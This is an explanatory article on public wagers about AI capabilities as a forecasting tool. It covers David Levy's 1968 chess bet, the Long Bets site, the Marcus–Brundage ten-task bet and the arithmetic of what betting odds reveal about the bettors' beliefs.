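# Public wagers on AI and robot abilities as a forecasting tool

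## What a public wager on AI is

At the end of May 2022, just after Elon Musk said he expected AI of human-level generality by 2029, the psychologist Gary Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus would win if no AI system managed three of five tasks in 2029, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Musk did not accept the bet.

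A wager, or bet, is an agreement between named parties that one will pay the other, or a charity, depending on whether a stated event has happened by a stated date. The parties are the people who stand to lose something. The proposition is the claim they disagree about, and the deadline is the date by which it has to come true. The stake is what a party pays if wrong. The odds are the ratio between the two sides' stakes, so $100 against $100 is even and $1,000 against $100 is ten to one. The judge decides which side was right, and that decision is the resolution. The terms are the written conditions covering all this.

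Scientists have made such wagers for centuries. The earliest that Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) found for *Wanna Bet?* dates from 1600, when Johannes Kepler bet a rival astronomer that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days, though it took him five years.

### David Levy's chess bet

The best-known early wager on a machine's ability began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, during a conference on artificial intelligence. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, had just won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher. McCarthy replied that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, asked for half of the bet.

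Levy gave a fuller account in a 2005 interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was earning £895 a year, so the stake was more than half his salary. He also had some evidence for his side, since a few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok wrote in the early 1960s. The three men shook hands on the bet at even odds, with a deadline of the end of August 1978.

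More opponents joined later. The AI researcher Seymour Papert wanted to bet that five years would be enough, but Levy called that unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet from him on the ten-year terms instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who helped write the chess program COKO, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie, who was thinking of working on chess programs himself, raised his stake from £250 to £500, which brought the total to £1,250.

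Levy settled the wager in 1978 with a six-game match against Chess 4.7 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. David Slate and Larry Atkin had written the program, which ran on a large computer in Minneapolis. Levy nearly lost the first game but drew it. He won the next two by making slow moves whose effects lay further ahead than the program could search. In the fourth game he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and the program won. He returned to slow play in the fifth game and won the match 3½ to 1½, with one game unplayed.

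The program's win in the fourth game could have led to a dispute, because nobody had written down the terms or named a judge. In a later magazine column, *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) described the bet as being about a match. But in both of Levy's accounts, McCarthy said at the party only that a program could "beat" him, and less gracious opponents might have argued that one game was enough. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid without complaint, but Kozdrowicki never paid.

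McCarthy sent a letter with his cheque, saying that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win, but the progress had come from programs that searched huge numbers of positions by brute force. The bet, however, set no condition on how the machine played. If a brute-force program had beaten Levy at chess in 1978, McCarthy would have won the bet, even though he did not regard this as the event he had forecast.

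In 1979 Levy bet the computing author Dan McCracken $1,000 that he would stay unbeaten for another five years, and he won that bet too, by beating Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion, in 1984. By then he could see the programs catching up and wanted no more bets, but he put up $1,000, and persuaded the magazine *Omni* to add $4,000, for the first team whose program won a match against him. Deep Thought did so in London in December 1989, by four games to none, the score Levy had predicted. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Deep Thought's makers took the full $5,000. McCarthy had correctly predicted that a program would beat Levy, but it happened eleven years later than he had bet, and a wager with a deadline scores only the timing.

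### Long Bets

Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand founded the website Long Bets in 2002, and its procedures settle most of what the Edinburgh handshake left vague. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the site. Kelly (2008), in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, calls it an "accountability mechanism" for people who make predictions.

To bet on Long Bets, a person first pays $50 to publish a prediction under their real name, with a written argument. The subject must matter to society or science, and the deadline must be at least two years away. Anyone may challenge the prediction with an argument of their own. It becomes a bet once the predictor accepts the challenger and the two agree on a stake of at least $200 each. Both pay upfront, so the loser cannot fail to pay later, as Kozdrowicki did. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of the growth, and gives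 the rest of the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the charity rule keeps the site legal in the United States.

Two further rules limit what bettors can express through a bet on the site: the odds are always even, and one side always wins outright. If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet; otherwise, the foundation decides.

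In Bet 1 on the site, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) disagree over whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, it must be taken for a human in a typed conversation with a judge who is trying to tell the difference. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, says no, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil says yes. Each put in $10,000. They took more care over the terms than Levy and McCarthy had. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which provide for a committee to work out the detailed procedure. The first bet on the site to be decided had a lighter subject. The actor Ted Danson won it in 2004, when Boston won baseball's World Series (Long Now Foundation, *Long Bet the Red Sox win so does Danson*, 2004).

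The site has never been busy. Gwern counted 29 registered bets in February 2017, nearly fifteen years after the launch, and blamed much of this on the even-odds rule. If one person thinks an event is 60% likely and another thinks it is certain, both would want the same side at even odds, so they can't bet against each other.

### What is not a wager

News coverage tends to run wagers together with several other things that look like them.

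An offer is a proposed wager that nobody has yet accepted. Marcus's challenge to Musk never got past this stage, although it grew. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, reported that other experts had raised the pool to half a million dollars within days and that Kelly had offered to host the bet. Without an opponent, none of that money was at risk. It is tempting to read Musk's silence as an admission, and Wadhwa and Marcus came close to doing so, writing that he should either take the bet or own up to having guessed. But well-known people attract far more challenges than they can answer, as Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, observed of a much less famous target. Silence is weak evidence about what someone believes. (Marcus did find an opponent in 2024, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, on different terms.)

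With a prize, unlike a wager, only the sponsor can lose money. The *Omni* challenge was a prize, because Deep Thought's makers owed Levy nothing if they failed. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner 1989) reports that the same program won another prize earlier in 1989. Levy moved from bets to a prize just as his confidence was fading, so it is risky to infer a sponsor's beliefs from the money offered. A sponsor may well expect to pay, or even hope to.

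Plain predictions have a date but no stake. In his 1984 column, Levy forecast that within about ten years a program would have beaten a grandmaster in a tournament game, and that no program would play Go above beginner's level. Anyone could check these later, but he risked only some embarrassment if he was wrong. Long Bets holds many more unchallenged predictions than bets, and about 207 of those predictions were still open when Gwern looked. Among those whose date had passed, Gwern counted more than three false predictions for every true one, so a $50 fee and a permanent public record were evidently not enough to keep bad forecasts out.

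People who answer a survey also stake nothing on their answers, and they are often anonymous. But researchers can put one survey question to thousands of people, while a wager records the views of only two people who disagreed strongly enough to bet.

A prediction market comes closer to a wager, since traders can lose what they put in. They buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price can be read as a probability. On Manifold, a site where people trade in play money, the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* will be settled by the Long Now Foundation's verdict on the bet. Traders can move its price as new AI systems appear, while the terms between Kapor and Kurzweil stay at the even odds set in 2002.

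### Why people bet in public

Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) makes the most developed case for betting on disputed questions. Hanson complained that academia rewards people for telling a good story and being popular with insiders. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what colleagues think today, and someone proved right twenty years later may have left the profession by then. He wanted researchers to gain credit for being right and lose it for being wrong, with more to gain the more unusual their position was. A bet at suitable odds would do this. He traced the idea back to about 1651, when chemical physicians shut out by the medical schools proposed to divide several hundred sick people by lot between the two camps, count the funerals, and bet 300 florins on the result.

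To show how a bet could help an outsider, Hanson used the example of Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast. Wegener could have offered to stake one unit against four, implying that his theory had at least a 20% chance of being right. Opponents who called it impossible would then have had to take the bet or accept that estimate. But Hanson was arguing for open markets, in which anyone could trade and the press could report the current odds as the state of expert opinion. A wager between two people makes whoever is wrong pay, but it leaves out everyone else's view.

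During the 2012 American election, the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the clear favourite, offered the television host Joe Scarborough a $1,000 bet on the outcome, with the money to go to the Red Cross. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, thought this improper. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs more to someone who is bluffing than to someone who means it, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He added a stricter test, that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his own model gave. In a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he argued that people also think harder before making a claim if they may have to bet on it.

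Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen objected that requiring people to bet would tax ideas in general. Bryan Caplan conceded part of this in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, arguing that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That seems about right for AI forecasts, since people often make confident claims about AI and rarely retract them.

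People also bet in public to get attention. Levy told the Computer History Museum that the publicity from his bet had been very good for his career, and he was also paid a fee to play the Toronto match. When Warren Buffett bet through Long Bets in 2008 that an index fund would outperform hedge funds, the site kept the bet off its public pages for about five months so that the two sides could coordinate press coverage, according to Kelly. Marcus's offer to Musk cost him nothing and received extensive news coverage.

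A public bet does not always attract attention. Gwern notes that most bets on the site have had little publicity, and that Buffett's had plenty because he was already famous. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, a London weather forecaster who was winning 80% of his bets against a bookmaker but could not get the official weather service to make even a token bet with him.

Still, people who make the longest bets must have some motive other than the payout. Gwern assumed that money held by Long Bets grows at 3% a year, against 7% in a stock index. A bettor who wants to do the most for a charity should then bet only if 2*p* × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup> exceeds 1.07<sup>*t*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of winning and *t* is the number of years. For a two-year bet, *p* has to be above 54%, and for a ten-year bet, above 73%. Beyond about 18 years, even a bettor who is certain to win would do more for the charity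 by investing in the index. The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil runs for 27 years, so each would have needed a 140% chance of winning by this formula.

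## What the odds say about the bettors' beliefs

Gwern's formula for Long Bets is a special case of a rule that applies to any wager. Suppose a bettor pays *L* if wrong, collects *W* if right, and thinks the chance of being right is *p*. The bettor expects to profit if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L*/(*L* + *W*), the break-even probability. This is 50% at even odds and 75% for someone who risks three dollars to win one.

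Gary Marcus's eventual bet with Miles Brundage is much more lopsided. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore has to think the probability of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, while Marcus only has to think it is lower than that.

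These odds reveal a lot about Brundage's beliefs but very little about Marcus's, since Marcus should take the bet whether he thinks the chance of success is 2% or 85%. An update to the announcement warns against assuming that anyone who wants ten-to-one odds expects to lose. It advises readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds" and attributes the odds to Brundage's strong confidence.

People also read too much into offers to bet. In 2022 the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu wanted to counter a post that gave a better than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet, at three to one in their favour, that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by 2030. Anyone who took the other side needed to be more than 75% sure of at least two milestones, but the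 offer implied only that Barnett and Besiroglu thought they had a better than 25% chance of winning. One commenter objected that he could believe the original post and still sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so people who believed the post should think them much likelier than 30%. That may be right, but it depends on how the milestones relate to the danger, which can't be inferred from the odds.

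### The bet on an AI market crash

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives the probabilities behind the bettors' odds, which most bettors never publish. The bet is between Remmelt and Marcus, a trader and forecaster (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is one. A crash means any two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with less than $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia. Remmelt's break-even probability is 5,000/30,000, about 17%. He put the chance of a crash at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%.

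Both men would have expected to gain at any price between 4% and 25%. With Marcus's stake fixed at $25,000, Remmelt could have staked anywhere from $1,040 to $8,330. At the price they chose, Remmelt expected to make $2,500 and Marcus $3,800, each by his own estimate.

Bargaining determines where the price falls within that range. Remmelt first offered $3,125 against $25,000, which has a break-even probability of about 11%, although elsewhere he had guessed a 40% chance of a crash, loosely defined. Asked about the gap, he said he wanted to make a profit and wondered whether he should have offered even less.

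After agreeing to the bet, Remmelt lowered his guess to one in eight. That was below his break-even probability, so he now expected to lose money, but he said he would stick to his commitment. He also described the bet as a hedge. If the market crashed, he would give the winnings to someone organising communities to resist the weakened AI companies. Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to him in a crash. His break-even probability is then 5,000/(5,000 + 2 × 25,000), or about 9%, so the bet is still worth taking at one in eight.

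The economics blogger Noah Smith made the general version of this point, which *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes approvingly. The risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. An engineer with shares in an AI company might bet on a crash just to insure them. Bryan Caplan replied to Smith and Tyler Cowen in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that if whole portfolios reveal beliefs better than bets do, the two of them should be able to work out a random person's beliefs from their investments. He's right that this would be hopeless, but inferring a probability from the odds still requires knowing why the bettor made the bet.

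The size of the stake matters too. One commenter on the crash bet liked the large amounts because small bets are cheap signals, and another replied that what counts is size relative to income. Under a standard economic model in which a person values every doubling of wealth equally, someone with $50,000 who risked $20,000 of it to win $2,000 would need to be 93% sure of winning, rather than the 91% that the odds alone imply. Someone with only $25,000 would need to be 95% sure. The correction is negligible for a millionaire, so the same stake is a stronger signal from someone with less money.

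### Stakes that go to charity

Marcus and Brundage both pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so neither will profit from the bet. The result only decides whether all $22,000 goes to a charity Brundage chooses or one Marcus chooses.

Suppose each would have given his stake to his own favourite charity anyway, and values a dollar to the other's charity at a fraction *v* of a dollar to his own. If Brundage wins, $2,000 moves to a charity he prefers, and he gains 2,000(1 − *v*). If he loses, $20,000 moves the other way, and he loses 20,000(1 − *v*). The factor (1 − *v*) cancels, so the break-even probability is still 10/11, but his real stake shrinks as *v* rises. If he thinks Marcus's charity is 80% as good as his own, losing is only as bad for him as wasting $4,000. If he thinks it is just as good, he loses nothing by being wrong, and the bet gives him no incentive to be honest.

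Without the pledge, Marcus would keep his $2,000 if he won. If Brundage didn't care about money Marcus kept, his own win would be worth the full $2,000 to him, while a loss would still cost him only $20,000(1 − *v*). With *v* at one half, he would need 83% confidence instead of 91%.

A commenter on *Long Bets by Confidence Level* pointed out that the bettor might think the opponent's charity does harm. In that case *v* is negative, and the bettor's real stake is larger than the sum wagered. A bettor who wanted to raise the real stake of a charity bet could ask the opponent to pick a cause that the bettor dislikes.

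### The cost of waiting

Suppose two people each put $1,000 into a shared account for seven years, and could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. Each $1,000 would have grown to $1,316. The winner collects $2,000, so each must believe their chance of winning is above 1,316/2,000, or about 66%. They will bet only if one thinks the event is more than 66% likely and the other thinks it is less than 34% likely.

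Two people who put the probability of an event at 60% and 40% clearly disagree, but there are no odds at which a bet is worthwhile for both. Each thinks he has a 60% chance of taking the pot, so together they expect to collect 120% of what they put in, and they could get 132% by leaving the money where it was.

Long Bets partly offsets this by investing the stakes. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* assumes 7% annual growth and finds that a bettor who is 60% confident breaks even at six years. The break-even point is 16 years at 75% confidence and 32 years at 90%. This calculation lets the whole pot compound and takes the foundation's share at the end. Gwern's formula is less favorable to bettors because it applies a lower growth rate every year.

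Prediction markets have the same problem. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents that she thinks is worth 60. She expects to make ten cents whether it pays out tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a safe bond at 4% would earn her more. Traders whose estimates are close to the market price therefore stay out of long-term markets.

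To test the effect of a long wait, Maresca had language models trade on events whose true probabilities were known in advance, with a wait of either four days or two years. The longer wait added a bias of only about 0.7 percentage points to prices, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in an earlier study of real markets. It reduced participation much more. The simulated traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets and 17% into the two-year ones, though interest on their positions raised the second figure to 62%. Simulated traders may be more rational than people, so the exact numbers may not hold for real markets. Still, a market can lose most of its traders and go on showing a price, and there is no record of the bets people decide not to make because of the wait.

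Bettors can keep earning interest on their stakes by paying only when the bet is settled. The delay then applies to both gains and losses, so it doesn't change the break-even probability, but the loser might not pay. At even odds, a bettor who sees an 80% chance of getting paid after a win needs 56% confidence to break even, instead of 50%.

### When winning makes money worthless

Bets on very powerful AI have a worse problem. Someone who bets that it will arrive soon can collect only after it has arrived, when they may be dead or living in an economy so rich that a thousand dollars means nothing. One person who read Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked what there was to win, since neither side would still care about the bet after AGI. Another complained that a believer would have to lock up money for eight years for a 33% return at best. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn slightly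 more over the same period.

Let *m* be the value of a dollar in the transformed world relative to a dollar in an unchanged one. A believer who stands to lose *L* or win *W* then breaks even at a probability of *L*/(*L* + *mW*). If *m* is one tenth, the believer needs 91% confidence to accept an even bet. If *m* is zero, no odds make the bet worthwhile. The sceptic loses only in the transformed world, where money is worth less, so offering the bet takes less courage than it seems to.

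One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Bryan Caplan paid up front in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky will pay him if the world is still here in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar deal from 2024, in which Vasco Grilo paid €10,000 up front for €20,000 back after the end of 2027. Grilo assumed he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, which would multiply his money by 1.20 over 3.67 years. Since the bet promised to double it, he would do at least as well by betting if he expected to receive, on average, at least 60% of the €20,000. That expectation depends on both humanity's survival and Colbourn's willingness to pay.

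For the believer, though, the bet is a loan at about 21% a year that they expect never to have to repay. A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's post asked why a believer wouldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Someone who couldn't borrow elsewhere might accept such a bet for the cash, whatever they thought about AI.

Besiroglu described another kind of bet in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), which he and Barnett offered to make as repeated two-year contracts. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds. At the end of each period, both privately give their current probability to an intermediary, who announces the two figures together. Either can then end the bet, and the average of the two figures determines who gets paid and how much. To keep the reports honest, each must also accept further bets at the probability they have just given.

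Suppose Alice thinks an event is 90% likely, Bob thinks it is 40% likely, and they bet $1,000 each at even odds. Two years later, neither has changed their mind. The average of their estimates is 65%, which is 15 points above the 50% implied by the bet, so under Besiroglu's procedure Bob owes Alice 15% of the $2,000 pot, or $300. A commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that Alice gets paid although nobody has learned anything, because the original odds were a better deal for her than for Bob. Another commenter doubted that opponents who think each other irrational would ever converge, and preferred to look for nearer-term events on which they disagree. That seems better where such events exist. Besiroglu meant his procedure for cases where the two sides can't find any, and it pays the winner while money is still useful.

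### How much one result can teach

A result favours whichever forecaster gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much. On Metaculus, a site where users forecast events without staking money, 54 people had at one count entered forecasts on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They gave Brundage a 17% chance. His side of the bet makes sense only if he puts his own chance at 91% or higher, so this comparison assumes 91%. If AI does eight of the tasks in time, that outcome was about 5 times as likely on his view as on the forecasters' (0.91/0.17). If it doesn't, the outcome was about 9 times as likely on their view as on his (0.83/0.09). A reader who had given both views equal credit would end up 84% confident in Brundage's view after a success, and 90% confident in the forecasters' after a failure.

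That is a lot to learn from one event, and it depends on the two forecasts being so far apart. If they were 60% and 40%, either result would favor one forecast over the other by only 1.5 to 1.

Nobody can do the same calculation for Marcus, because the bet doesn't include his probability. If he thought success was 80% likely, a failure would favour his forecast over Brundage's by only about 2 to 1, but Brundage would still owe Marcus's charity $20,000.

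The crash bet shows that a bettor can win the full payout on an outcome that is only weak evidence for his view. In early 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and by the commenter's estimate both it and Anthropic had already passed their thresholds for 2026. Marcus agreed and asked for his $5,000. But he had given this outcome a 96% chance and Remmelt had given it 75%, so as evidence it favours Marcus's view by only about 1.3 to 1. A crash would have favoured Remmelt's by about 6 to 1. The bet also didn't test much of what Remmelt believed, which was that investment would probably collapse by 2029 while subscription revenue might mostly hold up.

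A long record is stronger evidence than a single bet, because the likelihood ratios multiply. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), Caplan expected soon to have won 22 bets out of 22. If the bets were independent, that record would favour someone who gave each of his wins a 90% chance over someone who gave each 70%, by about 250 to 1. Several readers argued that he mostly bets at even odds against overexcited people that nothing dramatic will happen. His record is good evidence that he is better calibrated than those people, but weaker evidence of how he would do against a market.

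### Offers that nobody takes

Caplan also argues that refusing to bet at all shows that people know, deep down, that they don't know what they're talking about. Gary Marcus has twice tried to get Elon Musk to bet since the 2022 challenge.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. He reported in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, that an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered moments later to raise the sum to $10 million. At Davos in January 2026 Musk gave the end of that year as the date, according to Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026). On 31 August 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level, leaving out whatever requires "shaping atoms". Marcus offered $1 million again. Musk answered neither offer,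 according to Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

If Marcus meant even odds, Musk's second silence is a bit stronger evidence of what he believed than his first. By saying "probably", Musk committed himself to little more than a 50% chance, and someone who is 55% sure would expect to make only $100,000 from a $1 million bet. His August prediction had no "probably", and someone 95% sure of it would expect to make $900,000 from a bet of that size.

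Musk's silence is evidence of disbelief only to the extent that he would have replied if he believed what he said. Suppose he ignores 98% of challenges like Marcus's when he means what he says and 99% when he doesn't. His silence should then barely change anyone's mind. These percentages are invented, but the silence is strong evidence only if the real gap is large, which is hard to believe of a very rich man with millions of followers. He wouldn't notice the money if he won, and Marcus would get the publicity either way.

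On Econlib in December 2024, the economist Scott Sumner gave more ordinary reasons for not betting, none of which depend on how sure he is of his opinions. He doesn't care about small sums, and he would want to consult his wife about large ones. Strangers might not pay. He would feel bad if he beat a friend, and if he beat someone famous, hostile readers would pester him with more challenges. He thought Musk would make a good opponent, because Musk is too famous to get away with not paying, but he assumed Musk would ignore his challenge.

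A lack of takers is harder to dismiss when a bet is offered to a whole community, since one person may decline just because they are busy or uninterested. Grilo offered to pay $10,000 if Metaculus' question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028. In the discussion under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo took the lack of takers as a sign that people don't really believe in short timelines. A commenter replied that the terms were a bad deal even for a selfish person who did. The commenter's explanation looks like the better one because the taker would be paid only once superintelligence existed, at least until someone makes the same offer with the money up front.

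An offer is also weak evidence of what the person making it believes. If Marcus thought there was a 1% chance that Musk would accept, his expected loss from offering $1 million was at most $10,000, even if he was certain to lose the bet. The extra money in 2024 would have come from Hankejh.

Since Musk never accepted, he and Marcus never had to agree on what would count as winning. On 22 November 2026, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the AI Claude, Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions and that robots couldn't match an untrained eight-year-old. Musk's August prediction excluded physical tasks, so a bet on it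 would probably have made LeCun's examples irrelevant. Musk would also have had to name the digital tasks that AI must do, and one famous proof would not have been enough to win.

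## How a capability claim becomes a term that can be tested

Unlike Musk, Miles Brundage had to say exactly what his prediction meant. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus replaced the vague question of whether AI would soon be generally intelligent with a list of ten tasks. For Brundage to win, AI must be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027.

Marcus had already proposed all ten tasks. Four appeared in his 2022 letter to Musk and seven in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, his April 2024 reply to Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any one human. The film task is on both lists. Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two need an expert, and that four are close to the limit of what the most capable people can do. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of their list fits this grouping.

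| Task | Human level | Where Marcus first proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | 2022 and 2024 |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult | 2022 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
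| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | 2024 |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description | Expert | 2022 |
| Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | Exceptional | 2024 |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Exceptional | 2024 |
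| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Exceptional | 2024 |
| Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Exceptional | 2022 |

The levels of human skill are loosely defined. In April 2024 Marcus listed legal briefs among the things that ordinary people do, and few ordinary adults could write an obituary for the *New York Times*.

Brundage needs eight successes, and only six tasks are below the exceptional level, so AI must do at least two of the four exceptional ones. Even if it does all six and the proofs, he still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality. Marcus wins if any three tasks fail, so failure on the book, the screenplay and the discovery would be enough. If the six easier tasks were certain and AI had the same independent chance at each of the other four, that chance would have to be about 69% for Brundage to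 break even at the odds he gave.

### Is eight out of ten too much to ask?

In comments on Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader wrote that the three prize-level tasks would show substantially more than general intelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Another said the AI would have to be better than 99% of humans, and a third raised the figure to 99.99999%.

Most researchers who have tried to define general intelligence in machines set a lower bar. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. On this scale, an AI is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, and "exceptional" if it reaches the 99th. A Nobel-winning scientist is well above the 99th percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI with a representative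 sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

Marcus has since co-authored a paper that sets a lower bar. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after the bet, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, not the combined skills of all such adults. An AI could meet this definition and still fail all three prize-level tasks.

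The high bar makes more sense as a reply to Musk, because someone who expects AI to be smarter than every individual human has little reason to object to Nobel-level tasks. Brundage hadn't made Musk's forecast, but he accepted the list, and the announcement describes the bet as a test of views he had already stated.

In 2022 Marcus required success at three out of five tasks, because an AI that managed only one or two would not have shown that it was general. Eight out of ten is a higher proportion but still allows two failures, so an odd weakness at video games would not decide the bet on its own.

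Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which seems right. But seven would be nearly as strong, and Brundage would lose the bet. For example, an AI that did the six easier tasks and the proofs would have a wider range of abilities than almost any living person. A win for Marcus could therefore be only weak evidence that general intelligence had not arrived.

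### Possible or deployed

Anyone drafting a bet on an AI ability has to choose whether to test what AI is doing in the world or what it could do if someone tried. Marcus and Brundage chose the second, so that AI wouldn't fail a task merely because no company saw money in it. A task counts if it is technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, which they put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Morris and colleagues also count potential rather than deployment, according to *Defining AI Agents*, since legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

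The drawback is that it is much harder to check whether a system could be built than whether one exists. If nobody has built a system for one of the tasks, someone has to build it or the judges have to guess. Eight demonstrations at the full allowance would take 80 person-weeks and $8 million of computing, far more than the $22,000 at stake, and the terms don't make anyone responsible for paying. AI companies will probably have tried most of the tasks for their own reasons, but it is less clear that anyone would spend a million dollars on a prize-worthy biography.

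A bet on what is possible needs a cost limit, since otherwise a bettor could win with an absurdly expensive stunt. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu bet on whether AI would be able to write first-rate mathematics papers on its own by 2030. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) limits the AI to $100,000 of computing per paper. The papers must be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. Fixing the year was sensible, because AI may have raised the standard by 2030.

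Litt describes the bet a little differently. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he gives the cost limit as comparable to that of human experts and the standard as the best few papers of 2025, and he doesn't mention number theory. The best few papers of a year are presumably better than a typical *Annals* paper, so an AI could meet the terms as Besiroglu describes them but not as Litt does. Litt now expects to lose, so the difference may never matter.

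### One system or several

Ten programs, each built for one task, could pass every test without any of them being general. Marcus's 2022 letter didn't address this, but in June 2024 he added a clarification that a single system had to do at least three of the five tasks.

He accepted a weaker condition from Brundage. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but the bettors allow some tailoring to each task, on the grounds that a person couldn't write a great screenplay either without ever having seen a film. The cost of the tailoring must stay low enough to rule out a system designed entirely for one task. (Marcus used the stricter standard again when he forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, a forecast listed in *2025 in AI predictions*.)

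Read literally, the terms rule out using ten separate systems but allow nine. The judges can decide how general the successful systems are, and may have to, because a company can put several models behind one chat window. One reader suggested that a specialised AI like AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose developers had just won a Nobel Prize, might do the scientific discovery task. But AlphaFold is the kind of single-purpose system the bettors wanted to exclude, and they also require that AI make the discovery with little or no human involvement.

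### One success or reliable success

Another reader complained that the bet had no rule about repeatability. An AI might produce one legal brief without invented cases by luck, and its supporters could show the judges only that brief. The wording addresses this for some tasks by requiring AI to "reliably" answer questions about novels and write code, and to learn "almost any" new game. It includes no such word for legal briefs, even though a lawyer can't use a system that invents a case in every tenth brief.

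The same rule would make no sense for Nobel-level discoveries, which even Nobel laureates rarely repeat. In April 2024 Marcus described the prize-level tasks as things that the most skilled humans can do "at least occasionally", a qualification that would have helped but is not in the bet.

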